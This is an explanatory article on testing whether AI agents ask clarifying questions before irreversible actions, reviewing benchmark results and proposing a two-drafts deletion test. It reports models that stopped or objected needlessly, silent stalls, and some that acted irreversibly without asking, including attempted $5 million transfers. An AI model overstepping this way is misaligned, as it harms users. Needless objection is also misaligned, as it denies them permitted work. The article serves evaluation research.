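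A tester who reads only the final message would count these runs as successes, while one who checks only the actions would pass silent stalls, which made up 17.8% of the should-stop runs. Counting silent stalls as passes would raise Kimi K2.5's pair score from 33.5% to 57.6%. A test therefore has to check both the message and the action log, and confirm that the question came before the irreversible step.

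The simulated environment must also let the wrong action succeed. Three models tried to transfer $5 million from a personal account, and only the low balance stopped them. A tester who looked only at the outcome would have concluded that they were cautious.

### Agents that ask when they should act

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a benchmark built around the shared-action test and found the opposite tendency. They compared four models on 2,160 matched pairs of problems such as choosing an apartment or scheduling a meeting. In each problem, the model has to act, ask about a preference, ask about the objective, or propose a change to the requirements.

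| Model | Single decisions right | Both decisions in a pair right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 70.4% |

Astra made 303 of its 321 errors in cases that called for action. It failed 14% of those cases and under 1% of the others, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test made up only of cases that need a question. Claude Sonnet 5 was similar, with 468 of its 551 errors in cases that called for action.

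The scores depended heavily on how the prompt described the answer. On a separate set of 540 pairs, Li and colleagues matched surface features that might reveal the right decision. Astra got both decisions right in 76.7% of these pairs with the original prompts, and in 98.3% when the prompt spelled out the allowed decisions and what each answer had to contain.

On a sample of the main benchmark, the same change raised Astra's pair score only from 85.7% to 89.2%. Also asking for evidence, such as the best action in each possible case, raised it to 95.2%. A model that has to write down an action may look for one before it decides to ask, but the study did not test this explanation. Because the pair score depends on the prompt as well as the model, a designer should test the agent with the prompt it will use in deployment.

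### Why models rarely asked in the puzzle

Astra's needless questions are hard to reconcile with the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, in which models asked questions on at most 17% of turns with images, even though they often chose the wrong piece. The difference could come from how recent the models are, the task, or whether the prompt offers asking as an option.

Model generation cannot explain all of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to hesitate too little in AgentAbstain, where it failed 35% of the cases that called for stopping and 10% of those that called for action. The same model tended to hesitate too much in the shared-action benchmark, where it missed 6% of the necessary questions and proposals but intervened needlessly in 11% of the cases where it should have acted. In the puzzle, GPT-5 asked more often than both the older GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.5, so newer models do not always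 ask more.

How much a model hesitates probably depends heavily on the task. The shared-action problems state the rankings in full and mark any missing comparison as unknown, while nothing in the puzzle tells the model that a second piece looks like the first. The best evidence that this difference matters comes from the puzzle study. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 became about 24 percentage points less likely to place a piece with each step towards a vaguer instruction, but look-alike pieces hardly made them hesitate.

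*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models became less likely to ask questions when the prompt included retrieved documents, whether or not the original question was ambiguous. An office agent that has just read both drafts might also be less likely to ask.

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of offering an agent the choice to ask a question or decline. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that the agent may do either if an important detail is unclear. In another version, they added a strict policy requiring the agent to check for such problems and stop if it found one.

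| Model | Measure | Original prompt | "You may ask" | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Pair score | 40.1% | 55.6% | 62.9% |
| | Needless objections | 5.4% | 9.9% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Pair score | 36.9% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| | Needless objections | 7.6% | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Pair score | 59.1% | 55.5% | 51.2% |
| | Needless objections | 18.8% | 29.1% | 40.7% |

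Permission to ask made all three models object more. This helped the two that had stopped too rarely but hurt Opus, which had been well balanced. *Knowing but Not Showing* found that models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to classify it but did not mention the ambiguity when they simply answered, which suggests why permission might work.

Reminding models that they could intervene had less effect in Li and colleagues' tests, where it barely changed the results and slightly reduced needless interventions. But the prompts already listed the allowed decisions, so this measures the effect of emphasizing the option to intervene, not of offering it. When the prompt instead supplied four complete answers to choose from, the pair scores of Astra and Gemini rose, but Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 81.7% to 67.0% and its needless interventions nearly doubled.

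How often models ask therefore depends on both the task and whether they are offered the choice. Any estimate of how much each contributes to the gap between the puzzle and the shared-action benchmark is conjecture, because the studies also differ in their models, images and scoring. A listed "ask" option might not have made the puzzle models ask about look-alikes, because a model that has not detected the second piece has no reason to ask.

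### A test for near-ties

None of these benchmarks varies how much better one option is than the other while keeping the evidence evenly balanced. A test for near-ties should do this, and it should separately vary the stakes, meaning how hard the action is to undo.

The options should come from a short, closed list. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) recommends games in which a listener must identify the object a speaker means, because in open conversation nobody can be certain when a question was warranted. A folder with two drafts is also a closed list, and the tester knows which draft the manager meant.

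The basic case is the two drafts with permanent deletion, where the agent should ask. It has three partners, each of which changes one fact so that the agent should act:

1. The drafts are identical copies. An agent that asks here is reacting to the two matching names or to the word "permanent".
2. The shared drive has a trash folder. The agent should move one file there and mention the other in its report.
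3. An email in the manager's mailbox shows which draft is still in use. The agent should find it and delete the other draft.

The tester then varies the value gap by changing how much unique work each draft contains, from none to £100 worth. The instructions should tell the agent roughly how much an interruption costs the manager, because it would be unfair to mark the agent wrong if it had to guess. If the agent is 55% confident and a question costs £3, asking before a permanent deletion is worthwhile when the value gap is above £6.67, as calculated earlier. With the trash folder, where undoing a mistake costs at most £4, asking is never worthwhile as long as the manager checks the report.

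Every case should appear with the files listed in both orders. The agent should ask equally often in both orders, and when it picks a file without asking, its choice should not depend on which file comes first. The manager should want the file that matches the name in half of the cases and the file that matches the date in the other half, so that an agent that always follows the name is right only half the time.

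The test should use the same prompt and software that the agent will use at work. When Liu and colleagues moved Kimi K2.5 to different agent software, its pair score rose from 33.5% to 45.4%. Running the test again with a prompt that lists "ask the manager" as a possible response would show how much the agent depends on being offered that choice.

One run per case is not enough. When GPT-5.5 ran AgentAbstain three times, results varied between runs for about 20% of the pairs. Six value gaps, two levels of stakes and two orders make 24 conditions, so 50 runs of each condition add up to 1,200 runs. If the order makes no difference, the tester can combine the two orders, which gives 100 runs for each combination of value gap and stakes and a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points. The runs should cover many different files, bookings and messages, since 100 runs on one folder mostly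 measure how the agent handles that folder.

### Reading the results

The tester plots the share of runs in which the agent asked against the value gap, with one line for permanent deletion and another for the trash folder. The figures below are invented to illustrate three kinds of agent.

| Value gap | Good agent, permanent deletion | Good agent, trash folder | Over-asker, either | Silent picker, either |
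|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 2% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| £2 | 6% | 2% | 95% | 1% |
| £5 | 30% | 3% | 95% | 2% |
| £10 | 72% | 4% | 96% | 2% |
| £20 | 93% | 4% | 96% | 3% |
| £100 | 99% | 5% | 97% | 4% |

For permanent deletion, the good agent's line climbs steeply around £6.67. It slopes because the agent can only estimate how much work each draft contains. With the trash folder, the line stays near zero. The other two agents' lines are flat in both cases, high for the over-asker and low for the silent picker.

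When deletion is permanent, the over-asker and the silent picker are each right in about 52% of the single cases with value gaps of £0 or £100. If each agent's results in the two cases are independent, the good agent passes 97% of the pairs, the over-asker 6% and the silent picker 4%.

The two levels of stakes reveal a fourth kind of agent, which asks before every permanent deletion and never otherwise. It would look perfect in a test that only compared permanent deletion with the trash folder at a value gap of £100. But it would still ask before permanently deleting one of two identical files, where the value gap is £0. Current models may have the opposite weakness and respond too little to the stakes. In AgentAbstain's should-stop cases, models objected in 63% of tasks that would have changed something and 62% of tasks that only called for a report.

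Errors near the threshold matter little. At a value gap of £5, acting has an expected loss of £2.25, so a needless £3 question wastes 75p. At a gap of £100, failing to ask wastes £42 on average. The tester should therefore report the average loss in pounds as well as the pair score.

An agent that rarely asks may be overconfident, or it may have a bad rule for when to ask. The tester can tell which by repeating the choice with the files in both orders to measure the agent's confidence. If the agent picks the same file 20 times out of 20, it probably doesn't see a near-tie, and the problem is its confidence. If its picks split 11 to 9 and it still deletes a file without asking, the problem is its rule for when to ask.

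### Checking what happens after the question

An agent can ask at the right time but ask the wrong question, such as a bare "Is it OK to go ahead?" The tester can check for this with a simulated manager who knows which draft is in use and reveals it only if the agent asks which draft that is.

This check should judge what the question asks and ignore its format. In the shared-action benchmark, Astra correctly chose to ask about a preference in 704 of the 720 cases that required it, but only 181 of its responses passed the check on their content. Much of this gap came from a mismatch between the prompt and the checker. When the prompt stated what an answer had to contain, the share of Astra's responses that passed every check rose from 51% to 94% across all types of cases.

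To check whether the agent uses the answer to its question, the tester can run the same case twice, changing which draft the manager is still working from. The agent should delete a different file each time. If it deletes "Proposal draft (old)" both times, the answer did not affect its choice. Good models seem to handle this step well, at least in small problems. In 540 cases that required a question or a change to the requirements, Astra took the right final action 99.1% of the time, compared with 99.8% when it received the missing information without having to ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse, but mainly because the checking program rejected 501 of its 540 first responses for having formatting marks around them.

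Only tests with people can show whether an agent's hesitation helps them decide better. Poelitz and colleagues measure this by taking the share of correct placements that people accept and subtracting the share of wrong placements that they accept. A message that makes people suspicious of everything lowers both shares, so it doesn't improve the score. In their study, precise descriptions improved the score, but adding hedges based on the model's uncertainty didn't improve it further.

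For the office agent, the tester could tell volunteers which draft they are still working from, then show half the full message about both files and the other half a bare request to confirm the deletion. The tester should record how often volunteers keep the right draft and how long they take to reply. The agent's stated lean should be wrong in about half the cases. If volunteers who know which draft they need still follow a wrong lean, the message is steering them, and the designer should remove the lean or make it less prominent.
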